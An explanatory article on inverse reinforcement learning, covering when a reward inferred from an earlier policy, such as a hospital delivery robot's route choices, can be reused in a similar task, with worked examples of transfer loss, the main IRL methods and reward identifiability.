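# Reusing reward functions inferred from earlier policies in similar tasks

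## Rewards, policies and what makes two tasks analogous

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act so as to maximise a numerical score, called the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem as a way to acquire a skill from someone who already has it and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

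People may want to reuse a reward after inferring it. For example, a hospital whose delivery robot has worked well for a year might want the robot in its new building to have the same priorities, or might want to check whether the priorities its engineers wrote for the new robot match the old ones. Researchers call the old setting the source task, the new one the target task, and the earlier decision-maker the expert, even if it is unskilled. Demonstrations are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions.

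### The delivery robot as a decision problem

A robot carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. It can take a six-minute route along dry corridors or a four-minute route that crosses ten metres of wet floor. The usual model for such a choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The states are the situations the robot can be in, such as its position in the building. The actions are the moves open to it. The dynamics give the probability of each next state for each state and action. For example, driving into a corridor usually brings the robot to the next junction, but a parked bed sometimes holds it where it is. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.) The reward is a number for each step. The discount factor, γ, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*.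 *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the immediate reward counts when γ is 0, and all rewards count equally when γ is 1.

The robot's reward is minus $w_1$ for every minute and minus $w_2$ for every wet metre. Minutes and wet metres are the features, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the reward parameters, or weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this weighted-sum form for tasks like driving, where it may be hard to write down exactly how a driver trades off different concerns.

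A policy, π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value is the discounted reward it can expect to collect from a starting state *s*:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. If γ is 1 and there are no parked beds, the value of a route is its minutes times $-w_1$ plus its wet metres times $-w_2$. Suppose $w_1$ is 1 and $w_2$ is 0.5, so a wet metre is as bad as half a minute. The dry route is then worth −6 and the wet one −4 − 5 = −9, so the optimal policy takes the dry route.

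### Why a reward might travel better than a policy

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell as calling the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

The robot's reward is more succinct than its policy, which needs an entry for every junction in the building. The reward needs only two weights and a way to measure minutes and wet metres. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) describes a very similar robot on a grid of squares. It gains 26 for delivering a package and loses 3 for entering mud and 1 for every action, so it will make two extra moves to avoid a patch of mud, but not four. All 25,600 demonstrations that Lee and colleagues could choose from are based on those three numbers. However, a robot that stores only the weights needs a map and some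 planning to work out a route, which it could skip if it stored the policy.

Suppose the hospital robot moves to a new building, where the dry route takes nine minutes and the short one takes three minutes but crosses eight wet metres. A copied route ("second left, then the lift") is useless there, because the second left leads somewhere else. A looser copied rule, such as "always keep to dry floor", still works but yields −9, while the short wet route yields −3 − 4 = −7. With the old weights, the planner chooses the short route without any adjustment, because it works out the route afresh from the new map. Gammelli and colleagues give the same argument for a robot driving across a city. If it copies an expert's turns, it can fail at intersections the expert never visited, but if it learns that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, it can look for such roads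 anywhere.

Smaller changes than a new building can also make a policy fail. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that slightly more noise in the dynamics may make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to repair it, but does not affect the reward. *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021) partly explains why. If the dynamics change while the policy and reward stay fixed, the policy visits different states, or the same states with different frequency. It may then spend its time in states where it never performed well.

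There is also a little evidence from people. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, showed participants how two simulated robots behaved and asked them to predict the robots' paths in unfamiliar layouts. The participants whose reasoning resembled IRL predicted best. Narayan did not assign participants a way of reasoning, so the better predictors may just have been better at puzzles.

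The portability claim is an argument, not a theorem, and it concerns the expert's actual reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a belief that needs conditions, and ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city. An inferred reward is portable only to the extent that it was inferred correctly, and many rewards can explain the same policy. For example, the dry route in the old building is optimal whether the penalty for each wet metre is half a minute or a whole minute. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. Its extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

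Even a perfectly inferred reward might include terms that should not be reused in a new task. People at the hospital presumably mind the robot driving over wet floor only because it might skid. In that case, $w_2$ partly reflects a belief about how these wheels behave on this floor, and the penalty serves no purpose in a building with non-slip flooring. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which even slightly confusing what people want with what they think will get it for them produces a policy that performs badly under the true reward.

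Some tasks also have no reward to carry over. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward function can capture certain tasks, including some defined by a set of acceptable behaviours. Suppose the hospital would accept a robot that always keeps left or one that always keeps right, but not one that mixes the two. A reward that made both habits optimal would make both moves optimal at every point, so any mixture would be optimal too. The designer could give the robot a memory of which side it has been using, but that would change the states.

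### Four kinds of resemblance

Two tasks can be similar in different ways. Taylor and Stone (2009) report in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* that methods for transferring knowledge from a source task to a target task have allowed the two to differ in their dynamics, states, starting states, goals, state variables, rewards, actions or number of objects. For reusing rewards, it helps to sort these cases by what stays the same.

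In the simplest case, the states stay the same and the dynamics change. The hospital's corridors are the same, but the lift on the dry route slows down, so that route now takes ten minutes. With the old weights, the dry route is worth −10 and the wet route is still worth −9, so the best policy is now to take the wet route, even though nobody's priorities have changed.

A new building has a new layout, with new junctions and objects, and only the features, such as minutes and wet metres, carry over. Lee and colleagues call a family of such tasks a domain, which they define as a set of MDPs that share their actions, reward and discount factor but differ in their states, dynamics and starting states.

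The robot may instead get a new goal and keep its side preferences, for instance if it stays in the old building but collects laundry. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a task as a particular reward function on a given MDP, so a new goal means a new reward, and the robot cannot reuse the old one whole. The part about time and wet floor can still carry over if someone can separate it from the part about delivering medicines. Even then, someone must judge which preferences still apply. A wet floor is just as slippery when the robot carries laundry, but a minute's delay matters less, so $w_2$ might carry over when $w_1$ does not.

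Finally, the discount factor or the planning horizon may change while everything else stays the same. Suppose the wet stretch in the new building comes in the first minute of the short route. With γ at 1, the short route is better, at −7 against −9. With γ at 0.9 per minute, the later minutes of the dry route count for less, and the totals are about −6.7 for the short route and −6.1 for the dry one. The robot now takes the dry route, although the map and the weights are the same. A planner that looks only three minutes ahead also picks the dry route, because it counts the puddle but not the minutes saved by crossing it.

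A real move to another hospital will often involve several of these at once.

### What has to match

An old reward must be defined in a new task before anyone can judge whether it is right for that task. Whether it is defined depends on how its designer, or the inference method, represented it. A reward that lists one number for each state and action needs the same states and actions in the target task, or a mapping from the new ones to the old. Matching labels are not enough. In Taylor and Stone's example, a simulated car on a hill has the actions forward, neutral and backward. If the car in the target task faces the other way, "forward" pushes it in the opposite direction, so somebody has to supply the mapping. A reward written as weights on features has looser requirements.

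| Part of the MDP | Reward as a list of states and actions | Reward as weights on features |
|---|---|---|
| States | Must match, or need a mapping | May differ, if the same features are measurable in the new states |
| Actions | Must match in meaning, or need a mapping | May differ, if the features still apply to them |
| Dynamics | May differ | May differ |
| Starting states | May differ | May differ |
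| Discount factor | May differ | May differ |

Some rewards depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. If the new task has different dynamics, it can produce transitions that never occurred in the source task, and a reward stored as a list would need an entry for each of them.

A reward can assign values in a new task without being suitable for it. Arora and Doshi expect that a learned reward will probably only need extending to any new states, which seems reasonable for an unfamiliar corridor with a puddle in it. But if the new building has ramps and the old one had none, the old weights include no penalty for ramps, so the planner will not penalise routes that use them. Nothing in the table guarantees that the old reward will lead to good behaviour, either. The dynamics and the discount factor may differ without making the reward meaningless, but changing either one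 changed the robot's best route in the examples above.

### Transfer loss

To say how well a reward has carried over, researchers need a measure. Write $R^*$ for the expert's true reward and $\hat R$ for the inferred one. Let $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ be the policies that are optimal for each of them in the target task. The transfer loss is the value given up by following $\hat\pi$, with the true reward as the yardstick:

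$$\text{transfer loss} = V^{\pi^*}_{R^*} - V^{\hat\pi}_{R^*}$$

Suppose the hospital's true weight on wet floor is 0.5 but the inferred weight is 1. In the new building, the inferred reward is −9 for the dry route and −11 for the short one, so the robot takes the dry route. Under the true reward, the dry route scores −9 and the short one −7, so the robot's choice loses 2, equivalent to two minutes. If the inferred weight had been 0.4, the robot would have taken the short route and the loss would have been zero, even though the weight was wrong.

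Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if the loss is at most ε under every member of the set. They allow the margin ε because exact transfer is unrealistic with a finite number of expert demonstrations. They also add a term to the objective that gives every reward a single best policy. In its common form, this term favours some randomness in the policy. Without it, a reward may have several best policies, and the loss depends on which one the planner picks.

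Arora and Doshi recommend comparing two policies by the difference in their values under the true reward, which they call inverse learning error. Transfer loss applies the same idea to the target task. They explain that comparing the rewards directly works poorly because rescaling a reward changes its numbers without changing the best policy, and two rewards that agree almost everywhere can still produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which the policies disagree also works poorly, because a single wrong action in a critical state can ruin the whole task. Both inverse learning error and transfer loss require the true reward, which is known in a simulation because the experimenter wrote it, but is not known for a human expert.

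### Two uses for an inferred reward

The obvious use of an inferred reward is to optimise it directly in the target task, as the planner did in the new building. Transfer loss is the natural test of how well this works, and a wrong weight does no harm if the planner still chooses the right routes.

The other use is to compare the inferred reward with the current reward, which engineers have specified for the target task and may have got wrong. Suppose they gave the new robot a $w_1$ of 1 and a $w_2$ of 0.1, and the old robot's behaviour suggests a $w_2$ of about 0.5. (Only the ratio matters, since doubling both weights changes no route.) In the new building both rewards select the short wet route, so watching the robot there would not reveal the difference. But at a corridor where a two-minute detour avoids ten wet metres, the robot would go through the water under the current reward and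 take the detour under the inferred one.

For this second use, the weights themselves are the result, so errors in them matter even when they don't change any route. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a related distinction between imitating an expert and understanding what the expert wanted. The inferred preferences need only help the imitation in the first case, but must be as faithful as possible in the second. A gap between 0.1 and 0.5 also doesn't show which number is wrong. The engineers may have given wet floor too little weight, the inference may have misread the old robot, or the new building may have better flooring.

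## How the objective behind an earlier policy is inferred

Before the hospital can reuse the old robot's reward, or compare it with the engineers' new one, someone has to work out the weights from the robot's behaviour. Most IRL methods do this by guessing and checking. In the common pattern that Arora and Doshi describe, the learner guesses a reward, solves the MDP to find the policy it would produce, compares that policy with the expert's behaviour, and adjusts the guess until the two are close. Solving the MDP is the slow part because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a situation. Ten variables with ten settings each make ten billion states.

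The methods differ over what counts as close, and over which reward to pick when many fit equally well. They also need different inputs.

| Method | What the expert supplies | Dynamics | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | A full policy | Known | One reward |
| Feature matching | Demonstrations | Known or simulated | Policies about as good as the expert's, with a reward as a by-product |
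| Bayesian IRL | Demonstrations (the analyst adds a prior) | Known | A probability distribution over rewards |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Demonstrations | Known | One set of weights and a partly random policy |
| Adversarial IRL | Demonstrations | Unknown, but the learner must be able to act in the source task | A reward, a shaping term and a policy |

### Linear programming

Suppose that in the old building, source task A, the dry route takes 10 minutes, while the short route takes 6 minutes and crosses 8 metres of wet floor. The robot always takes the dry route. If it is choosing optimally, −10$w_1$ must be at least −6$w_1$ − 8$w_2$, so 8$w_2$ is at least 4$w_1$. We can therefore infer only that $w_2/w_1$ is at least 0.5, and watching the robot make the same choice again would not narrow that range.

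In the target task, the robot chooses between a 12-minute dry route and a 5-minute route with 10 wet metres. The dry route is better only if 10$w_2$ exceeds 7$w_1$, meaning $w_2/w_1$ is above 0.7. Robots with ratios of 0.6 and 0.9 behave identically in the old building but choose different routes in the new one, so the old policy does not determine which route to take in the new building.

Ng and Russell's method from 2000 writes down inequalities like these for every state at once. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in each state is $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities with which action *a* leads from each state to each other state. The value of following the expert satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the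 condition for the expert to be optimal from the fact that an optimal policy always picks the action whose next states are worth most. For every other action *a*, and in every state,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

*R* is the only unknown in these inequalities and enters them linearly, so a standard linear-programming solver can handle thousands of them. But many rewards satisfy them all, which is the degeneracy problem again. Ng and Russell choose the reward for which the expert's action beats the next-best action by the largest margin, summed over the states. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the two additions this needs. The first is a cap on the size of the reward, since otherwise the solver could increase the margin without limit by scaling up every reward. The second is a penalty on the absolute values of the rewards, which favours rewards that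 are zero in most states.

Maximising the margin breaks ties between rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, but it can select an implausible one. In task A the margin is 8$w_2$ − 4$w_1$. If both weights must lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is small, the solver sets $w_2$ to 1 and $w_1$ to 0. This reward fits the old robot's behaviour perfectly but gives time no weight, so a planner using it would drive for an hour to avoid a single wet metre. The planner would also take the dry route in the target task, although the old robot's behaviour doesn't support that route over the other.

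The method needs a good estimate of the whole policy, which is hard to get if the expert seldom visits some states (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011, *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*). In some MDPs, every action has an equally good alternative, so there is no margin to maximise. Ng and Russell also described a version for recorded trajectories, which replaces the list of rewards with a weighted sum of features (The Gradient).

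### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng avoided the need for a full policy by looking at what the expert collects along the way. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to accumulate:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $w$ is the vector of weights and $\mu(\pi)$ is the policy's feature expectations. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, any policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's also has a value within ε of the expert's, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true weights.

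The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

At the end, a designer can pick an acceptable policy from the collection, or the learner can choose among the policies at random, with probabilities that bring the average closest to the expert's.

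Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that skips the search in step 2. Its first guess at the weights is the expert's feature expectations minus those of the starting policy. For the robot, let the features be minus the minutes and minus the wet metres, so that a positive weight is a penalty, and leave out discounting. The expert's totals in task A are (−10, 0). If the learner starts with the short route, its totals are (−6, −8), so the first guess is $w_1 = -4$ and $w_2 = 8$. The dry route is best under those weights, so the learner matches the expert exactly and stops after one round. However, the inferred reward gives the robot 4 for every minute it spends travelling, so a planner using it in another building would take the longer of two dry routes.

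This does not contradict anything Abbeel and Ng proved. They state that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, and their guarantee covers only performance in the task that the expert demonstrated. Within that task it is a strong guarantee, because the number of demonstrations required depends on the number of features, however many states there are. In one of their experiments, 64 features were enough to describe the rewards on a grid of 16,384 squares. The sufficient number of demonstrations is

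$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

for *k* features and a failure probability of δ. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 95% chance of success, about 1,750 demonstrations suffice to get within 1 of the expert's value, on a scale where the best possible value is 10. This is a worst-case bound, and fewer will often do.

### An expert who sometimes takes the worse route

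Now suppose the logs record the robot taking the dry route on 90% of its trips in task A, perhaps because porters sometimes overrode it. The robot also worked in another building, source task B, where the dry route takes 9 minutes and the short route takes 5 minutes and crosses 5 wet metres. There it took the dry route on 60% of its trips.

If the robot always chooses optimally, it can mix two routes only when they are equally good. Mixing in A therefore requires 8$w_2$ = 4$w_1$, and mixing in B requires 5$w_2$ = 4$w_1$. Both equations hold only if $w_1$ and $w_2$ are zero, so a few imperfect trips rule out every reward except one that is useless because it rates all routes equally.

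*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that Ziebart and colleagues made a similar criticism of margin methods. These methods require the expert to outperform every alternative by a clear margin, but real demonstrations are noisy, and the features always leave out something the expert cared about.

The usual remedy is to assume a soft-optimal expert, who chooses better actions more often but not always. Let *Q(s, a)* be the total discounted reward the expert can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The probability of each action is then

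$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}$$

where σ is the temperature. For two routes, the odds of going dry are $\exp((V_{dry} - V_{short})/\sigma)$. With a $w_1$ of 1 and a $w_2$ of 0.6, the dry route in A is better by 0.8, so at a temperature of 1 the robot takes it 69% of the time. At 0.1 it almost always does, and at 10 it is close to tossing a coin.

The soft-optimal model gives every demonstration some probability, so a mistake by the expert makes a reward function less likely without ruling it out. How often the expert takes each route also shows how much better one is than another, whereas an always-optimal expert's choices show only which is better.

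### Bayesian IRL

If a reward makes some behaviour more likely, Bayes' rule can run the inference backwards. Ramachandran and Amir proposed this in 2007. The analyst starts with a prior, which says how plausible each reward is before anyone looks at the data, and multiplies it by the probability of the expert's recorded actions:

$$P(R \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto P(R) \prod_{(s,a)} \frac{\exp(Q_R(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q_R(s,a')/\sigma)}$$

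The result is a distribution over rewards. For simplicity, suppose the hospital knows that $w_1$ and the temperature are both 1, and thinks $w_2$ is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. It then observes ten trips in task A, nine of them by the dry route. The probability of 0.8 rises to about 78%, that of 0.6 falls to 22%, and that of 0.4 falls to almost zero. In the target task, the dry route is better if $w_2$ is 0.8 and worse if it is 0.6. The average $w_2$ is about 0.755, so a planner that maximised expected reward would choose the dry route. The distribution also shows a 22% chance that this choice wastes the equivalent of a minute on each trip, which methods that return a single reward do not show.

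Realistic problems have too many possible rewards to list, so Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis sample them. Their program draws a reward and a temperature from the prior, solves the MDP, and calculates how probable the resulting policy makes the demonstrations. It then keeps or rejects the draw by comparing it with the last one it kept. They found 10,000 samples enough for their test problems, which were small, randomly generated MDPs and mazes. Policies optimised for the inferred rewards earned more of the demonstrator's own reward than the demonstrator did, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Ng and Russell's method did not improve on the demonstrator on average, and was often much worse.

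That is encouraging for anyone whose expert is unskilled, since the inferred reward can be more useful than the behaviour it came from. But the test conditions were favourable, because the simulated demonstrators followed the soft-optimal rule that the inference assumed, and the new policies ran in the same environment as the old ones.

The prior also matters, and methods without an explicit prior may still use one implicitly. Rawat and Rust report that the reward Ng and Russell's method chooses is the most probable one under a prior that favours rewards close to zero in most states. The other drawback is the amount of computation, because every sample requires solving an MDP. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) reports that researchers had by then demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments.

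### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many policies can collect the same feature totals as the expert, so feature matching alone does not determine which one to choose. Ziebart and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), chose the most random policy, as measured by entropy, on the reasoning that any less random policy would assume some regularity that the data do not contain. Gleave and Toyer show that the reward comes from solving this problem. The standard way to maximise entropy subject to one constraint per feature assigns each constraint a number, called a Lagrange multiplier. These multipliers are the reward weights, and the resulting policy is the soft-optimal one.

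When the dynamics involve no chance, the model has a simple form, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out. With the temperature at 1, the probability of a whole trajectory ξ grows exponentially with its total reward:

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi))}{Z(w)}$$

Here φ(ξ) is the trajectory's feature totals, and *Z(w)* is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The learner looks for the weights that make the *N* recorded trajectories most likely, so it maximises

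$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( w \cdot \phi(\xi_i) - \log Z(w) \right)$$

The slope of log *Z(w)* turns out to be the average feature totals that the model itself predicts. So the gradient, per trajectory, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla \mathcal{L}(w) = \bar\phi_{\text{expert}} - \mathbb{E}_w[\phi]$$

or the expert's feature counts minus the model's. In task A the robot averages 9.6 minutes and 0.8 wet metres per trip. A learner that starts with both weights at zero predicts an even split between the routes, which averages 8 minutes and 4 wet metres. The real robot gets wet less and takes longer than that, so the learner raises $w_2$ and lowers $w_1$, and repeats until the averages agree.

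In a larger MDP, each repetition has two passes. The learner works backwards from later states to earlier ones to find the soft-optimal policy for the current weights, then forwards to find how often that policy would meet each feature. The backward pass uses a modified value:

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$$

The modified value is higher when a state offers several good options. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood used the ordinary value, in which only the best option counts. The two values give different route probabilities in buildings with uneven branching. Suppose there are three equally good routes, one to the left of the first junction and two to the right. With the ordinary value, left and right are equally likely at the junction, so each route on the right has a probability of 25%, whereas with the modified value each of the three routes has a probability of one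 third. An analyst who used the ordinary value could therefore mistake an effect of the building's layout for a preference.

The 2008 method measured the randomness of whole trajectories, including chance events the expert does not control, and Gleave and Toyer explain that this biases the model towards gambles. For example, a lift might take 2 minutes or 12 with equal probability, averaging 7, while a ramp always takes 6. With a $w_1$ of 1 and a temperature of 1, a model that weights whole trajectories sends the robot to the lift 96% of the time, because the 2-minute ride gets so much weight. Ziebart and colleagues later replaced this measure with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the expert's own choices and lowers the figure to 27%.

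### The robot's weights from two buildings

For the hospital robot, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. At a temperature of 1, going dry 90% of the time in A means that

$$8w_2 - 4w_1 = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.197$$

That is one equation with two unknowns. If $w_1$ is 0, then $w_2$ is about 0.27, and the robot would go dry 94% of the time in the target task. If $w_1$ is 2, then $w_2$ is about 1.27, and it would go dry 22% of the time. Both pairs fit task A exactly, so evidence from a single choice in one building doesn't determine the new choice, even when the expert is soft-optimal.

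Task B supplies another equation:

$$5w_2 - 4w_1 = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 3$w_2$ = ln 6, so $w_2$ ≈ 0.597 and $w_1$ ≈ 0.645. In the target task, the dry route is then better by 10$w_2$ − 7$w_1$ ≈ 1.46, which gives about an 81% chance of taking it. B helps because its short route saves the same four minutes as the first building's but crosses five wet metres instead of eight. Another building with the same saving and eight wet metres would only have repeated the first equation, leaving the two weights undetermined.

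The 81% is a prediction of what the old robot would do. A planner that optimises the inferred reward will take the dry route every time, because the ratio of the weights, about 0.93, is above 0.7. The planner's choice depends only on that ratio, but the prediction also depends on the temperature. If the temperature were really 2, both weights would double and the prediction would still be 81%, provided the robot stayed just as erratic in the new building.

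The answer also depends on the logs being accurate. If the logs had recorded that the robot took the dry route on 50% of its trips in B instead of 60%, the inferred weights would have been about 0.92 for minutes and 0.73 for wet metres, and the predicted share of dry trips would have dropped to 71%.

### The same inference in economics

Economists had been doing much the same thing since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rust extended McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of choices in 1987, well before Ng and Russell's paper. Rawat and Rust compare the two fields and show that the economists' standard model and maximum-entropy IRL give the same choice probabilities.

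Economists and IRL researchers explain the formula differently, however. In the economists' version, the decision-maker always picks the best option, but its value includes a component that the analyst cannot see. For example, a porter who sends the robot through the water may have an urgent vial to deliver. If these hidden components follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the choices look random to the analyst, with exactly the soft-optimal probabilities. In the IRL version, the randomness comes from error or a taste for variety. We cannot tell these explanations apart from recorded choices alone, but the difference matters for reuse. Nobody would want to copy errors into a new building, but urgent vials will probably need delivering there too, perhaps more often.

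Economists also found a shortcut. Rust's original algorithm solves the whole MDP again for every trial value of the parameters, as maximum-entropy IRL does. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 how to avoid this. They first estimate the choice probabilities directly from the data, then use the fact that

$$\sigma \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

The robot calculation did this when it converted 90% to ln 9. For a reward with *K* features, the analyst solves only *K* + 1 systems of linear equations, once, before fitting the weights. But noise in the estimated probabilities carries over into the weights, making them less precise than those from the slower method.

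Economists infer the reward mostly to predict behaviour under conditions not yet observed, such as a new tax, so reusing it in a changed task was part of their purpose from the start.

### Adversarial IRL

Most of these methods require the learner to know the dynamics, and the standard maximum-entropy algorithm also has to list every state. That is infeasible for a robot with many joints or one that steers by camera. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) replaces the calculation with two models trained against each other. A policy is trained to behave like the expert, and a classifier, called the discriminator, is trained to tell the policy's behavior from the expert's. The learner doesn't need a formula for the dynamics, but it must be able to run its policy in the source task or a simulator of it.

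Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Train the discriminator to separate the expert's recorded moves from the policy's.
3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward.
4. Improve the policy on that reward.

For a move from state *s* to *s′* by action *a*, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the expert made it has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp(f(s,a,s'))}{\exp(f(s,a,s')) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

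Here *f* is a learned score, usually a neural network, and π is the current policy. The policy's reward is log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which simplifies to *f* − log π(*a* | *s*). The second term is a bonus for actions the policy seldom takes, so the policy is again maximising reward and entropy together. Its trial runs also provide a sample of trajectories, which replaces the sum over all trajectories in *Z(w)* that would be too large to compute.

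Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can no longer distinguish them, and *D* is 0.5 everywhere. In GAIL, an earlier adversarial method that imitates without trying to recover a reward, the discriminator has no special structure and is useless as a reward at that point. In Fu and colleagues' form, a *D* of 0.5 means that *f* equals log π, so the score still holds information, but not the kind needed for reuse. In task A, *f* would be about −0.11 for the turn towards the dry corridor and −2.30 for the turn towards the short one. Those numbers reproduce the robot's behaviour perfectly in the old building, but they contain only which turn to take, with no information about minutes or wet metres. Rawat and Rust note that the logarithm of the choice probabilities always fits the observed behaviour, whatever the true reward is.

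Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The reward term is *g*, and *h* is a shaping term that captures the value of being well placed for what comes next. Suppose γ is 1 and *f* is added up along a route. Each state's *h* is added once and subtracted once, except at the two ends, so *h* contributes the same total to every route from the pharmacy to the ward and doesn't affect which route is best in the source task. This is called potential shaping. After training, the learner discards *h* and keeps *g*.

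The split alone does not guarantee that *g* matches the true reward, so Fu and colleagues also make *g* depend only on the state. This prevents it from directly encoding which turn to take. They prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, then at the optimum *g* equals the true reward and *h* equals the value function, each up to an additive constant. The proof also requires a technical condition on how the states connect. The hospital robot roughly meets these assumptions if each step takes the same time, since the penalty for a step then depends only on whether the floor is wet. A penalty for sharp braking would violate the assumption about the reward because it would depend on the action.

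Rawat and Rust explain that when the reward does depend on actions, changes in *g* can offset changes in *h*, so the split is no longer unique. Economists deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in advance. In a study Rawat and Rust describe of people reading serialised fiction, the researchers set the reward for giving up on the story to zero and measured the other rewards relative to that.

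A constant added to the reward at every step makes no difference in a task that never ends, because every policy collects it equally. But if the delivery task ends when the robot reaches the ward, adding a constant to every one-minute step is equivalent to changing $w_1$. If the constant is +1 and the true $w_1$ is 1, the robot no longer gets more reward for arriving sooner.

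## What theory says about transfer from a single earlier task

The robot's behaviour in task A fitted a whole line of weights. Moving along that line by raising $w_1$ by 1 and $w_2$ by 0.5 adds 10 to the penalty for each route, because the dry route takes ten minutes and the short one takes six minutes and crosses eight wet metres. Since both penalties rise equally, the choice between the routes stays the same. In the target task, the same change adds 12 to the dry route's penalty and 10 to the short route's, so it can affect the choice.

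Theorists have worked out, for MDPs of any size, which changes are harmless in this way and what happens to them when the task changes. They mostly assume that the learner knows the exact old policy, the old dynamics, and how the expert's choices depend on the reward. If a problem remains even under these ideal conditions, more demonstrations of the same policy won't remove it.

### Potential shaping and the feasible set

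Ng, Harada and Russell described the main family of harmless changes, potential shaping, in 1999. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and change the reward for each move to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The term *h* in adversarial IRL has this form, and the potentials cancel along a trajectory in the same way. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, all that remains is

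$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Shaping in this form adds the same total reward to every trajectory from a given starting state, so the best policy stays the best. This holds under any dynamics, because the shaping terms cancel regardless of how likely each transition is.

A soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to shaping and no further. To see why, start from the soft-optimal rule. With the modified value from maximum-entropy IRL, the rule simplifies to $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Since *Q* is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state,

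$$R(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The expert's policy determines the first term but not *V*. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that for any *V*, there is exactly one reward that has *V* as its value function and π as its soft-optimal policy.

The feasible set contains all the rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. Cao and colleagues measure its size by counting unknowns. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward has *nk* entries, but the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves *n* unknowns, one for each state. In a building with 1,000 junctions and four actions at each, knowing the old policy perfectly still leaves 1,000 of the reward's 4,000 numbers undetermined.

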